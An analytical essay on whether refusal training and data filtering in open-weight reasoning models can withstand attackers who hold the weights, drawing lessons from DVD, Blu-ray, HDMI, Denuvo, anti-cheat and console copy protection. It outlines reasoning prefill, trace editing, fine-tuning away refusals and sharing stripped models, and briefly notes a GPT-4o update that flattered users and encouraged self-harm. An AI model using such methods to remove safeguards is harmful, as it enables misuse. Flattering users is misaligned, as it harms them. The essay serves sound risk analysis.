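# Can safeguards hold inside open-weight reasoning models that the attacker fully controls?

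## What full control over a reasoning model gives an attacker

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. DeepSeek and Alibaba in China and Meta and OpenAI in the United States have released well-known ones. Many recent ones are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers train these models to decline requests for seriously harmful help, such as instructions for a biological weapon. Companies that keep their models closed do the same, but they can also monitor how people use the models, which run on the companies' own servers. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has full control over their copy. They run it on their own hardware, where nobody else can monitor its use, and they can read and alter its inputs, outputs, internal states and weights.

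As open-weight models improve, it matters more whether a safeguard (anything meant to stop a model from giving harmful help) can hold under those conditions. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by four months on average since January 2026. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives a range of 3 to 12 months, depending on the capability. Developers of closed models have rated some of their models a high risk for cyber and biological misuse and have added protections. According to the Consensus, open-weight models cannot be effectively safeguarded in the same ways.

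### How a reasoning model arrives at an answer

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The open-weight reasoning model gpt-oss-120b has a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The model computes how likely each token is to come next, given the text so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers used in this computation. gpt-oss-120b has about 117 billion of them, stored in a 60.8-gibibyte file, and runs on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. OpenAI used 2.1 million processor-hours to produce that file, which anyone can now download.

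Developers set the weights in stages. In pre-training, the model processes a huge body of text while the training program adjusts the weights to improve the model's predictions. Most of the model's knowledge of subjects such as chemistry or chess enters the weights at this stage. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a small set of examples. It changes the same weights at a tiny fraction of the cost, and anyone who has the weights can do it.

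The reasoning trace is the text a reasoning model generates before its final answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates it with a riddle whose answer is a coffee bean. A model without reasoning gave the answer as a sugar cube. A reasoning model compared a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues in its trace, then gave the correct answer. The trace consists of ordinary tokens, and the model predicts each new token from all the text before it, so the answer depends on what the trace contains.

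Refusal training comes late in a model's training. Developers show the model examples of good refusals, or reward it for declining, until a refusal becomes the likely response to a harmful request. The resulting refusal behavior is a trained tendency to decline, and it doesn't show whether the model could comply.

As a harmless example, suppose a developer trains a reasoning model never to reveal the Budapest Gambit, a chess opening in which Black offers a pawn on the second move. When a user asks for the moves, the model notes in its reasoning trace that the opening is off limits, then politely declines. How well that refusal protects the moves depends on what else the user can do.

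### Three degrees of access

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. Filters that block harmful questions or answers are part of the system. The safety report lists seven degrees of openness, but three situations are enough to show when each safeguard no longer applies.

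Claude Opus 5.5 is a hosted model with hidden reasoning. Users cannot switch the reasoning off, and by default they do not see its text, as Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* explains. Classifiers, which are separate programs that look for dangerous content, run alongside the model and can decline a request in biology or cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the company returns the reasoning in encrypted form and, on its newest models, checks whether anyone has changed the earlier conversation since the model produced that reasoning. If someone has, the request fails or the model continues without the old reasoning. Anthropic built this check to prevent distillation, which means training another model on Claude's output, rather than to stop people asking for weapons. Still, it leaves users with very little control over the reasoning. According to an earlier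 version of Anthropic's documentation, users could write the first words of an answer, but not while using extended reasoning.

A user of such a service can ask for the Budapest Gambit in a hundred wordings, and one of them may work. The Singapore Consensus cites a 2025 competition in which participants found over 60,000 successful exploits against 19 AI products. But the provider sees the attempts, and it can ban the account and fix the weakness for all users at once.

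Some providers give users more control. DeepSeek's *Chat Completions API* reference for its hosted models describes a beta feature that lets the user write the beginning of the answer. The user can also supply a reasoning prefill, an opening to the reasoning trace that the model must continue. In the chess case, the user could write a first line of reasoning that treats the gambit as an ordinary topic. Any refusal would then have to follow words the model would not have chosen. The user still cannot access the weights, and DeepSeek still controls the system around the model. It can cut off an answer when a content filter flags it, and it asks business customers for user identifiers to help it handle unsafe content.

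An attacker who downloads the weights can run the model without a provider. They can write the prefill, and they can also pause the model partway through its reasoning trace, change or delete what it has written, and let it continue (trace editing). They can fine-tune the model on a few dozen harmless conversations, such as ones in which an assistant readily explains chess openings. They can also leave out any filter the developer supplied with the model.

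| Safeguard | Hosted, reasoning hidden | Hosted, user may begin the answer | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output filters | Provider runs them | Provider runs them | User can leave them out |
| Monitoring | Provider can see use | Provider can see use | None |
| Account bans | Possible | Possible | No account exists |
| Later fixes | Reach everyone | Reach everyone | Reach only those who install them |
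| Refusal behavior | User can work on it through messages | User can also supply the words before it | User can also retrain or edit it |

Some companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that this can override the model's safety training even though the weights never leave the server. But the provider can still inspect the training examples and withdraw the service.

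### What is left after the download

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, a survey by Casper, O’Brien and colleagues (2026), is the fullest account of this problem. It describes 16 unsolved problems, from choosing training data to tracing modified copies. Its list of safeguards specific to open-weight models excludes external filters because anyone with the weights can trivially disable them. Tse and colleagues make the same point in their framework for Concordia AI, a safety organization, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models. They write that safety training is the only mitigation that still applies after a release.

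That is slightly too narrow. They also recommend removing hazardous material from the training data, because nobody can reactivate a capability the model never learned. So two kinds of safeguard come with the model file: the behavior the developer trained into the model and the gaps the developer left in its knowledge.

A company can open a closed model at any time, but releasing the weights is irreversible. Casper and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and went back to the previous version after outside testers found that the update flattered users and encouraged self-harm. Had the same fault turned up in gpt-oss-120b, which is downloaded more than 3 million times a month, OpenAI could have published a corrected file and asked people to use it. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which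 makes it harder for casual users to get, but a motivated person will look for a copy elsewhere.

Because publishing a model's weights is irreversible, some developers delay it. Z.AI first gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners, then offered it as a hosted service, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. A staged release gives the developer time to find problems, but once the weights are public, an attacker has the same control over the model as over any other open-weight model.

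### Refusal, knowledge and skill

A developer who wants to keep people from learning the Budapest Gambit can target three different things, and much confusion about safeguards comes from mixing them up.

Refusal is the easiest safeguard to train, but it leaves the reasoning steps for harmful tasks in the weights. If an attacker removes the refusal behavior, the model will write those steps out.

The developer could also try to keep the model from knowing the gambit, either by removing every text about it before pre-training or by trying to erase the moves afterwards, which researchers call unlearning. A model that doesn't know the moves can't reveal them, even if it never refuses. But the user can fine-tune it on an opening manual. Using fine-tuning to bring back an ability that the developer had suppressed or left out is called relearning. The user can also paste a page of the manual into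 his question. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model that had learned almost nothing about biological threats answered questions on the subject well when given a textbook or paper containing the answer. They add that nobody has yet tested how such a model compares with a knowledgeable one on complex real tasks. Human experts search better than laypeople, and the same may be true of models.

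A model may also have the skill to work out an answer it was never taught. A strong chess model that has never seen the gambit can analyze Black's replies to White's second move and discover that Black can push the king's pawn and offer it. To prevent this, the developer would have to make the model worse at chess, and then few people would want it. Reasoning models are good at this kind of analysis, which makes the problem worse. Tse and colleagues, using DeepSeek's R1 as an example, argue that better reasoning makes misuse more practical when a model remains open to manipulation. Casper and colleagues see the same difficulty in computer security, where the abilities needed to attack a system overlap heavily with those needed to defend it. They leave open whether filtering the training data can separate the two.

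*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI's study of what an adversary could do with gpt-oss, describes how the company trained the model to refuse harmful requests and filtered hazardous biosecurity material out of its pre-training data. OpenAI also cut several biology-related datasets by about half. According to Casper and colleagues, the filtering was ineffective in this case, although other teams have had success with the method.

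Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI assumed that determined attackers could train the refusals away. Its staff therefore fine-tuned the model for biological and cyber misuse and found that it stayed below the company's threshold for high capability. The decision to publish rested on how much the model could do without its refusals. This case for release works only as long as the model is weak enough in the dangerous fields, and it will be harder to make for each stronger generation.

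### Careless users and determined attackers

People can also remove safeguards by accident. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) showed that fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used datasets can weaken a model's safety training, though less than deliberate tampering does. For example, a chess club might fine-tune our model on annotated games to get livelier commentary, and unintentionally shift the weights that made it refuse to explain the Budapest Gambit. The model would then explain the opening to anyone who asks.

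This kind of accident is comparatively easy to guard against. The club does not search for weaknesses or try other settings when the refusal survives, and it would probably install a corrected version. A determined attacker does the opposite in each case. A defense that survives ordinary fine-tuning is therefore useful to the club, but its survival may be weak evidence that it would stop an attacker.

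Tse and colleagues divide those who might misuse a model into four groups. Ordinary users rely on ready-made tricks without changing the weights. Skilled developers have one machine and public fine-tuning tools. Professional teams can retrain the whole model, and well-resourced actors have data, money and computing power comparable to the original developer's. Even running the largest open-weight models takes a lot of hardware, so the framework attributes most of the risk from frontier models to well-resourced actors.

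The same paper explains why this is only partly reassuring. A capable team can strip the safeguards and publish the altered model for ordinary users to download. Copy protection fails in the same way, known as "break once, run everywhere": once one person breaks it, everyone else can copy the result. This is already routine. Casper and colleagues count thousands of shared text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Users still need a machine that can run the altered model, but they don't need the skill to remove the safeguards themselves.

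### What it could mean for a safeguard to hold

Casper and colleagues rule out safeguards that can never be removed. They write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model, and that the most developers can hope for is to make harmful fine-tuning "sufficiently onerous". The difficulty of training a comparable model from scratch also limits how much protection a safeguard can provide, because an attacker who can do that does not need to defeat the safeguard.

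A more modest reading of "hold" is that safeguards should be expensive to remove. Removal cost is the money, data, skill and time someone needs to defeat a safeguard while keeping the model useful. Tamper resistance is the degree to which the safeguard stays in place when someone changes the model, usually measured by the number of fine-tuning steps it survives, each a small adjustment of the weights. Inventors of new defenses often report that they survive thousands of steps or more, but Casper and colleagues' survey finds that the best last several hundred when other researchers attack them. Even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, so a high step count can still correspond to a trivial expense. Suitable training data might be a more serious obstacle, since examples of dangerous work are harder to find than harmless ones, but the survey treats this as unsettled.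 Once an altered copy circulates, others can use it without removing the safeguard themselves.

A defense could also work by making the model incompetent once an attacker removes its refusals. Suppose a model refuses to discuss the Budapest Gambit, a chess opening, and any fine-tuning strong enough to remove that refusal also ruins its chess. The attacker would gain little more than the opening moves, which are in books. This might be enough protection in dangerous fields, because someone who needs an AI model to plan an attack needs a competent one. So far, though, defenses that withstand repeated fine-tuning usually reduce the model's general knowledge and fluency considerably, according to Casper and colleagues. Honest users are affected from the day of release, whether or not anyone attacks the model.

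## How copy protection failed on discs, cables and games

Film studios and game publishers sold protected files to people who controlled their own machines long before anyone released an open-weight model. With a lot of money at stake, they have tried for about thirty years to make those protections hard to remove.

### The customer is also the adversary

Encryption usually protects two people who trust each other from a third who wants to read their messages. In copy protection, the recipient may also be the attacker. A studio sells an encrypted film to a customer who must be able to watch it but may also want to copy it. The customer's player therefore has to contain everything needed to decrypt the film, including a key that the manufacturer can hide but not remove.

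Marks (2000), a lawyer at Time Warner, explained to the US Copyright Office why copy protection is difficult, in an article he had written with Bruce Turnbull, a lawyer for the electronics company Matsushita. They wrote that creative works can't be locked in a vault like gold, because that makes them worthless. The protection also has to work on equipment from many manufacturers, including equipment people already own. Record companies could not start encrypting music CDs, for example, because existing players would have been unable to play them. Marks and Turnbull expected dedicated hackers to be able to defeat any technical measure, and thought such measures could do little more than "keep honest people honest" and put an obstacle in front of everyone else.

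### DVDs

The studios refused to release films on DVD without copy protection. In 1996, Matsushita and Toshiba offered them the Content Scramble System (CSS), which encrypts the film and divides the keys between the disc and the player. To get the player keys, manufacturers had to sign a license that required them to keep the technology secret and to build players that would not make digital copies.

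According to Marks and Turnbull, the designers of CSS wanted to make copying difficult for ordinary consumers with home equipment, prevent anyone from easily creating a tool that others could use, and add little cost to players and computers. The last aim led to a compromise. Computer companies adapted the original design, which suited specialized chips, because decrypting a film in software would have taken nearly all of a standard computer's processing power. CSS also used a key of only 40 bits, which made it weak even for its time.

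Studios began selling DVDs in early 1997, and CSS, the encryption on the discs, lasted about two and a half years. The federal court for the Southern District of New York described how it was broken in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Reimerdes* (2000). In late September 1999, a 15-year-old Norwegian named Jon Johansen and two people he knew only online reverse-engineered a licensed player, working out how it operated from the finished product. They found the algorithm and the keys, and wrote a program called DeCSS that decrypted DVDs.

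Anyone with a Windows computer could now do the same without understanding how it worked. An expert for the studios decrypted a shop-bought copy of *Sleepless in Seattle* in 20 to 45 minutes. He then spent 10 to 20 tedious hours compressing it and exchanged the compressed version with a stranger online for a copy of *The Matrix*. The exchange took about six hours.

The designers of CSS had planned for a leak by making it possible for new discs to leave out the keys of a compromised player. But within weeks a programmer published weaknesses in the cipher that exposed all the valid player keys, so revoking one of them was pointless. Replacing CSS might have made the players in more than five million American households obsolete. The studios kept CSS and sued people who distributed DeCSS. In July 2026, volunteers were still publishing new versions of a free program that decrypts DVDs.

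### Blu-ray and HD DVD

The industry designed its next system to recover from a break. The Advanced Access Content System (AACS) protects Blu-ray and HD DVD discs, which went on sale in 2006. It uses a strong public cipher with 128-bit keys. *AACS: Extracting and Using Keys*, a post by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, explains that the player uses its device keys to obtain a title key from the disc, then uses the title key to decrypt the film. If someone extracted a player's device keys, the studios could revoke them by making new discs on which those keys did not work.

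Some AACS players were programs for ordinary computers. Such a program has to keep the keys in memory while it plays a film, so the computer's owner can look for them there without breaking the cipher. In late December 2006, about eight months after the first discs went on sale, a programmer released a tool that could decrypt a disc if the user already had its title key. Princeton CITP's *AACS Decryption Code Released* (2007) correctly predicted that the tool was only the first step, while some people dismissed it because most users had no way of getting title keys.

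Title keys soon appeared online. In February 2007, another hacker published a processing key, an intermediate key that opened every disc then on sale because all the discs used the same set of processing keys. Princeton CITP's *AACS: Slow Start on Traitor Tracing* points out that the studios could have limited the damage by using different sets on different discs, as AACS allowed, but had not done so.

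The organization in charge of AACS could have revoked the compromised programs' keys at once, but paying customers would then have been unable to play new discs. In April 2007 it announced new versions of the programs, according to Princeton CITP's *Software HD-DVD/Blu-ray Players Updated* (2007). Issuing new keys was quick, but restructuring the software to hide them better had taken months, and studios reportedly postponed some releases. A post on Freedom to Tinker, the Princeton center's blog, predicted that attackers would extract the new keys within a month or so. They took about that long, and Techdirt's *AACS Update Cracked Before It Even Hits The Market* (2007) reported the break on May 18, four days before the first discs with the new keys went on sale. One later update failed on the day its first disc came out in August 2008, and another lasted about six months.

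Revocation also had a strategic weakness, which Princeton CITP's *AACS: Game Theory of Blacklisting* (2007) describes as a game between the AACS authority and one attacker. The attacker has extracted a player's device keys and keeps them secret, but every week he buys a few discs and publishes their title keys. Suppose the authority finds out which player he used. If it revokes the device keys, he has no more reason to keep them secret, so he publishes them, and anyone can use them to decrypt every older disc. If it does nothing, he keeps publishing title keys for some new films.

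The authority should revoke the keys only if the new releases this would save are worth more than the older discs that are still protected. An attacker who understands this can avoid revocation by publishing slowly enough to keep the value of those new releases just below that of the older discs. A defender who can respond to a break may therefore have good reason not to.

### The HDMI cable

A film also needs protection on its way from the player to the television. High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP) encrypts the signal on connections such as HDMI and checks that the devices at both ends are licensed. Intel published the specification in February 2000. A central authority uses its master secret to calculate a public key and a private key for every device.

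In November 2001, *A Cryptanalysis of the High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System*, by Crosby, Goldberg and colleagues, predicted how HDCP would fail. HDCP calculates keys linearly from a master secret, so each device's pair of keys gives an attacker simple equations about that secret. Forty suitably different pairs are enough to solve for it within seconds, much as forty different shopping receipts can reveal the prices of forty goods. HDCP had a revocation list for compromised devices, but the list would not stop someone with the master secret, who could create new keys that were not on it.

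Princeton CITP's *HDCP Could Have Been Better* found no sign, about five years after the warning, that it had changed the industry's plans. In 2010, after HDCP had worked for nine years with a publicly known flaw that could break it completely, someone published the master key. Dark Reading's *Intel Confirms HDCP Encryption Key Leak* reported that Intel had confirmed the key was real.

The leak of the HDCP master key did less immediate damage than DeCSS. Schneier's *Master HDCP Key Cracked* quotes a commentary explaining that software could defeat CSS, but defeating HDCP required custom hardware. The studios mainly worried that manufacturers would build and sell illegal devices. Pirates also had little need for the HDMI signal because they could already decrypt the discs.

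The repair was a new protocol, HDCP version 2, which did not fix version 1 on devices people already owned. Cryptography Engineering's *Reposted* (2012) examined version 2 partly because its author could find no serious public review of its complicated cryptography. In 2001, Crosby had suggested several improvements to version 1, including a nonlinear calculation. His last suggestion was to give up, because he thought the designer had lost once someone could examine the hardware. Console makers sealed their hardware to try to prevent such examination, and had more success.

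### Denuvo

Denuvo, which has protected PC games since 2014, had a somewhat easier task than protecting films. A film is passive data that anyone can copy after decrypting it once, whereas a game is a program that can check whether it is running on a licensed machine. Pirates have to defeat these checks, which Denuvo makes hard to find and alter.

*The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, a 2002 paper by Biddle, England and two other Microsoft engineers, states that such a protection needs a licensed machine whose identity nobody can fake, and that the code checking this identity must be hard to change. They considered this more feasible than protecting films, because the program does not also have to hide secret keys. Still, people had already broken every software copy protection then in use.

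Denuvo seriously delayed pirated releases for a decade, according to TorrentFreak's *Game Pirates Beat Denuvo with Hypervisor Bypasses* (2026). Crackers usually had to defeat it again for each game. Some games were cracked within days, others only after months, and some never. Paying customers complained that the checks slowed their games down, which the company denied.

This changed in late 2025 and early 2026. First, a cracker defeated newer versions of Denuvo by conventional means. Outlook Respawn reports that these included the version in *Resident Evil Requiem*, which was cracked within weeks of the game's release. Then pirates began using a method that works on many games. According to HotHardware, this method places a layer of software beneath the operating system, which gives Denuvo false information about the machine. The game program can stay intact because its checks still run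 but get the wrong answers. Biddle and colleagues had warned of this when they wrote that nobody should be able to fake the machine's identity.

TechSpot reported that pirates were bypassing the protection of major new games within hours and releasing dozens of older ones every day. *Denuvo cracked* (Fontana, 2026) reports that by April 29, 2026, Denuvo had apparently failed for practically all single-player games. Irdeto, which owns Denuvo, promised updated versions for the affected games. According to Tom's Hardware, it also said the new protection would not reach deeper into the operating system. That reassures customers but limits the fix, because the bypass works beneath the operating system.

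### One copy supplies everyone

In each of these cases, very few people had the skill to break the protection. Biddle and colleagues explain why this didn't help the publishers much. They use the word "darknet" for all the ways in which people share copies, from discs passed between friends to file-sharing networks. Their argument rests on three assumptions:

1. Some users will obtain any widely distributed work in a form they can copy.
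2. Users will copy a work if they can and if it interests them.
3. Fast connections link the users to one another.

If all three hold, the result is "break once, run everywhere", because every recipient can pass on a perfect copy. If each person with a copy gives it to one new person a day, a single copy becomes more than a million in 20 days. The New York court compared older piracy to a poisoned well, which authorities can close, and DeCSS to a contagious disease, which keeps spreading after they find the first patient.

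Once someone breaks a protection, people can share the unprotected work, such as a decrypted film, or the tool that removes the protection. Biddle and colleagues call a system weak against "break-once, break everywhere" if a method that defeats one copy of the protection also defeats the others. Their main example of a weak system is CSS. In a strong system, what someone learns from breaking one player doesn't help them break the next. The four protections differ a great deal in how well they resist this kind of spread.

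| Protection | What attackers had to defeat | What this opened | What the industry could still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSS | One licensed player | Every DVD | Very little without replacing players |
| AACS | One software player | Every disc sold so far | Keys for future discs |
| HDCP | The master secret | Every version 1 connection | The protocol in new devices |
| Denuvo, until 2025 | The protection of one game | That game | The protection of later games |
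| Denuvo, 2026 | The checks on the machine | Nearly all single-player games | Later versions of the checks |

Even strong copy protection has a limited effect on works that people can copy. It may force pirates to break the protection again for each film, but one decrypted copy of a film is enough to supply everyone who wants it.

The assumption about fast connections is the easiest to question. Biddle and colleagues agree that a weak protection can be highly effective if people share copies only within small, isolated groups, because a break in one group doesn't reach the others. But even a sophisticated protection is useless, they argue, if copies instantly reach everyone who wants them. They placed the situation in 2002 between these extremes. Music was easy to share, but downloading a film took so much patience that most people would rather pay a few dollars to rent it. Connections are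 now much faster, so slow downloads mostly no longer discourage people from copying films and games.

### What the law added

The US Congress tried to slow the spread of circumvention tools with the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. Section 1201 prohibits circumventing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. It also prohibits offering the public a tool that is designed mainly for circumvention, is marketed for it, or has little other commercial use.

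The ban on tools was the more useful part, because people usually circumvent protections in private. In the DeCSS case, the defendants, who published a hacker magazine, argued that a cipher as weak as CSS did not "effectively" control access to films. The court rejected this because a law that covered only unbreakable measures would be useless. Publishers could therefore sue even after a protection had been broken. An appeals court upheld the decision in 2001, according to The IT Law Wiki.

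The ruling did not remove DeCSS from the internet. After a preliminary order in January 2000, the defendants took the program off their website but kept linking to other sites that offered it. By July they were linking to nearly 500. The law also had no force in countries without a similar one. Marks and Turnbull noted that Norway had none when Johansen published the program, and a Norwegian court later acquitted him.

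The law probably had more effect on companies. A manufacturer that wanted to sell DVD players openly had to sign the CSS license and accept its rules, because selling an unlicensed player that decrypted films risked a lawsuit. This kept DVD-copying machines out of ordinary shops. The law did little to stop anonymous people from sharing software for free.

The act also discouraged some of the people who might have found weaknesses early. Its exceptions for encryption research and security testing are narrow. In a personal statement published with his and his colleagues' presentation on HDCP, Scott Crosby wrote that he did not expect to analyze any more such systems while the act existed in its current form.

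### Why publishers still pay for protection

Game publishers keep paying for Denuvo despite this record. William Volckmann, a researcher at the University of North Carolina, estimated what they get for their money in *Revenue effects of Denuvo digital rights management on PC video games*, a 2025 paper in the journal *Entertainment Computing*. His sample is 86 games that used Denuvo on Steam, the largest online store for computer games, and came out between September 2014 and the end of 2022, according to KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release*.

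Volckmann compared the revenue of games after crackers defeated Denuvo with that of similar games that were still protected at the same age. This was possible because the cracks came at different and largely unpredictable times. Comparing protected with unprotected games would be misleading, because publishers may choose Denuvo for the games they expect to sell best. Steam does not publish sales figures, so he estimated them from user reviews and player numbers.

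According to Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy*, a crack in the first week reduced a game's revenue by about 20 percent, while a crack after six weeks reduced it by about 5 percent. Heise's *Games* reports that a crack after twelve weeks made almost no difference. Slashdot gives the average loss as 19 percent, while Heise gives a mean of 15 percent and a median of 20 percent over the first twelve weeks.

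Take a game that would earn $10 million if nobody cracked it. By these estimates, a crack in the first week costs the publisher about $2 million and a crack after six weeks about $500,000. Holding out for six weeks is therefore worth about $1.5 million, even if the protection then fails permanently. The publisher profits from using Denuvo if its price plus any sales lost to customers who dislike it is less than that.

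A game earns most of its money soon after release, so by the time a late crack appears, most of the people willing to pay full price have already bought it. Volckmann concluded that publishers could remove Denuvo after twelve weeks with minimal losses, and might gain customers who had refused to buy a game with it.

These estimates are weakened by their use of reviews and player numbers, which are imperfect substitutes for sales. Crack dates may also be less random than the method requires. For instance, if crackers start with the most popular games, the timing of a crack partly reflects how well the game was going to sell anyway.

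Biddle and colleagues predicted that vendors would probably earn more by selling unprotected files, because a protected file is less convenient than the pirated copy it competes with. Volckmann found that working protection preserves a substantial share of early revenue, which complicates this prediction. But he measured what publishers lose when Denuvo fails, rather than how many customers it drives away while it works, so both could be partly right.

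Volckmann's data also end before the events of 2026. If pirates can bypass Denuvo within hours of a release, publishers may still lose less than the full first-week loss his figures suggest, because the new method requires players to switch off security features on their own computers. Ordinary cracked copies did not involve that risk, and Outlook Respawn reports that some players are unwilling to take it.

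## Why some consoles and online games held out longer

Other companies faced the same kind of adversary as the film studios and did better. Nobody publicly broke the core security of Microsoft's Xbox One console for more than twelve years. Satellite broadcasters locked pirates out again several times after their security was broken. Makers of online games have never eliminated cheating, but some have made it expensive and unreliable. In all these cases the company kept back something the customer needed, which the seller of a DVD could not do.

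### Anti-cheat software

An online shooting game runs partly on the player's computer and partly on the company's servers. The most popular cheats are aimbots, which aim for the player, and wallhacks, which show opponents through walls. Wallhacks work because the game often stores every opponent's position in the computer's memory, even when an opponent is not drawn on the screen.

Most anti-cheat software tries to protect the game on the player's machine. In *Anti-Cheat*, Collins, Poulopoulos and colleagues (2024) classified the methods by reading forums where cheat developers discuss them. The software compares the game's files with known good copies, looks for foreign code inside the running game, and searches for other programs that might be reading its memory. When it catches a cheater, the company can ban the account or the computer, which it recognizes by the serial numbers of its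 parts.

A cheat with more privileges than the anti-cheat software can hide from it. Windows restricts ordinary programs, which run in user mode, far more than it restricts device drivers and the kernel (the core of the operating system). Many anti-cheat systems therefore install a kernel driver. Windows normally loads only signed drivers, and Microsoft signs the anti-cheat companies' drivers but not the cheat sellers'. The game *Valorant* goes further by loading its driver when the computer starts and keeping it running even when nobody is playing. Many players objected to this because of privacy and security concerns.

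The other approach is server authority. The company's server keeps the official record of the match and never sends a player what he should not see. If an opponent is behind a wall, the server withholds his position from the player's computer until he is about to come into view, so a wallhack can't reveal it earlier. But the server has to work out who can see whom many times a second. It also has to send each position slightly early to allow for network delays, which gives a cheater a small advantage. Withholding positions can't stop aimbots, because a player has to see an opponent to shoot him.

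Collins and colleagues asked whether defenses on the player's machine achieve anything, given that every game they examined had cheats on sale. They ran 14 experiments on each of 11 popular shooting games, imitating the components of a cheat, and ranked the games by how well the anti-cheat software responded. They also collected cheat prices from 21 websites and, for 37 days, recorded which cheats nine of those sites listed as working.

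| Game | Where the anti-cheat software ran | Strength rank (of 11) | Average cheat uptime |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Valorant* | Kernel, from startup | 1 | 50% |
| *Fortnite* | Kernel | 2 | 70% |
| *Overwatch 2* | User mode | 6 | 74% |
| *Call of Duty: Warzone* | Kernel | 8 | 72% |
| *Counter-Strike 2* | User mode | 9 (tied) | 86% |
| *Battlefield 1* | Mostly on the server | 11 | 98% |

Cheats cost more for games with stronger defenses. The correlation between price and defense strength was 0.948, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Cheats for well-defended games also tended to fail more often, with a correlation of -0.765 between defense strength and cheat uptime. A game's popularity had almost no relationship with the price of its cheats, which makes it less likely that sellers simply charged more where they had more customers.

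Eleven games are a small sample, and a correlation cannot show that strong defenses caused the high prices. The experiments also left out server-side analysis of how people play, which some of these companies rely on. Still, half the cheats that Collins and colleagues were monitoring for *The Finals* went down within a day after one quick fix. A larger update a few days later took five cheats offline for two to seven days before the sellers got them working again.

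Cheaters also don't use all the control they have over their machines. A seller needs a product that thousands of customers can install, so the study assumes that customers run an unaltered copy of Windows. The 2026 attack on Denuvo did require players to change their machines, and enough of them were willing. A person who removes the safeguards from an AI model doesn't face this constraint, because his customers need only the finished file. Nobody can ban him for a failed attempt either, whereas a cheat developer may lose an account or a computer's access to the game each time the company catches a test.

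Selling cheats still brings in a lot of money despite all this. Collins and colleagues estimated from web traffic and typical online purchase rates that the 80 cheat sites they surveyed together earn between $12.8 million and $73.2 million a year.

### The Xbox One

A console maker has more control than a PC game company because it designs the whole machine. It also has a stronger motive to prevent piracy. Companies often sell consoles below cost and earn the money back on games, so piracy threatens their entire business.

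Chen, an engineer who worked on the Xbox One, explained in the talk *Guarding Against Physical Attacks* (2019) how Microsoft prepared for an owner with tools and plenty of time. According to *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019), an account of a similar talk by Chen from the firmware company 3mdeb, Microsoft's main assumption was that it could trust only the processor's silicon, whose features were too small for an owner to modify at a reasonable price. Microsoft assumed that an attacker could read or alter everything else, including the hard drive, the memory and every signal entering or leaving the chip.

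The keys were therefore inside the chip. When the console starts, it runs the boot ROM, a small program built permanently into the silicon. The boot ROM checks the signature of the next piece of software before running it, that piece checks the next, and so on up to the game. Each key is available only during the stage that needs it, and then not again until the console restarts. The processor also re-encrypts the game under a different key before putting it into memory, so someone who searched the memory, as hackers had done with Blu-ray players, would find only encrypted data.

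According to 3mdeb, Microsoft wanted to make modifying a console cost more than buying ten games, or about $600. An owner who expected to pirate fewer games than that would lose money. The design did not try to stop attacks that required laboratory equipment worth thousands of dollars.

Microsoft could also fix most of the design after selling the console. According to the abstract of the RE//verse conference talk *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), the company protected each layer of software separately and changed the keys between versions, so breaking one version did not give access to later ones. In 2024, an attack called Collateral Damage gave users control of the part of the system that runs apps, but De Meo reported in *Xbox Series X New Kernel Exploit Collateral Damage Released Online* that it did not allow piracy. Microsoft fixed the flaw and withdrew the app that the attack used, according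 to Xbox One Research's *A few things have happened since the last news recap* (2024).

The boot ROM was the only important software that no update could change. In March 2026, the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen showed that he could take control of it by briefly disturbing the chip's power supply twice during startup. Schneier on Security's *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (2026) quotes a report that the attack compromises every level of the console and lets an attacker decrypt its games and system software. Microsoft cannot patch the flaw. The console went on sale on November 22, 2013, so its deepest layer of protection lasted a little over twelve years.

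The break has had limited consequences so far. Pure Xbox (2026) reports that it works only on the original 2013 Xbox One and requires several changes to the hardware, which few owners would attempt. TechSpot mentions speculation that someone will build a chip to automate the attack, but notes that newer consoles, with updated security, have largely replaced the Xbox One.

Low demand for hacks probably helped the Xbox One hold out for twelve years. *The 'Unhackable' Xbox One Finally Got Hacked* (2026), a post on a personal blog, argues that few people had much reason to attack the console. Nearly all its games were also available on PCs, where pirates could get them more easily, and hobbyists could legally run their own programs by paying $19 for an official developer mode. The rival PlayStation 4 offers some support for this view. It sold twice as well, and Kotaku writes that people considered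 it jailbroken by 2016, although Chen was still describing it in 2019 as safe from piracy. But the Xbox One's design must also have deterred some people who did want to break it. Gaasedelen had to build his own instruments to observe the chip, and even then his attack did not work on later models.

### Pay television

Satellite broadcasters had a harder problem in one respect, because they sent the same scrambled signal to everyone, including people who had not paid. They expected their security to be broken and designed it to be cheap to repair.

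Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering* (2020) explains the design in its chapter *Copyright and DRM*. The receiver contains the expensive electronics that unscramble the picture. The keys are on a smart card, a plastic card with its own small computer, which the customer inserts into the receiver. If pirates break the system, the company mails customers new cards instead of replacing the receivers. The broadcast also carries messages addressed to individual cards, for instance to switch one off when its owner stops paying.

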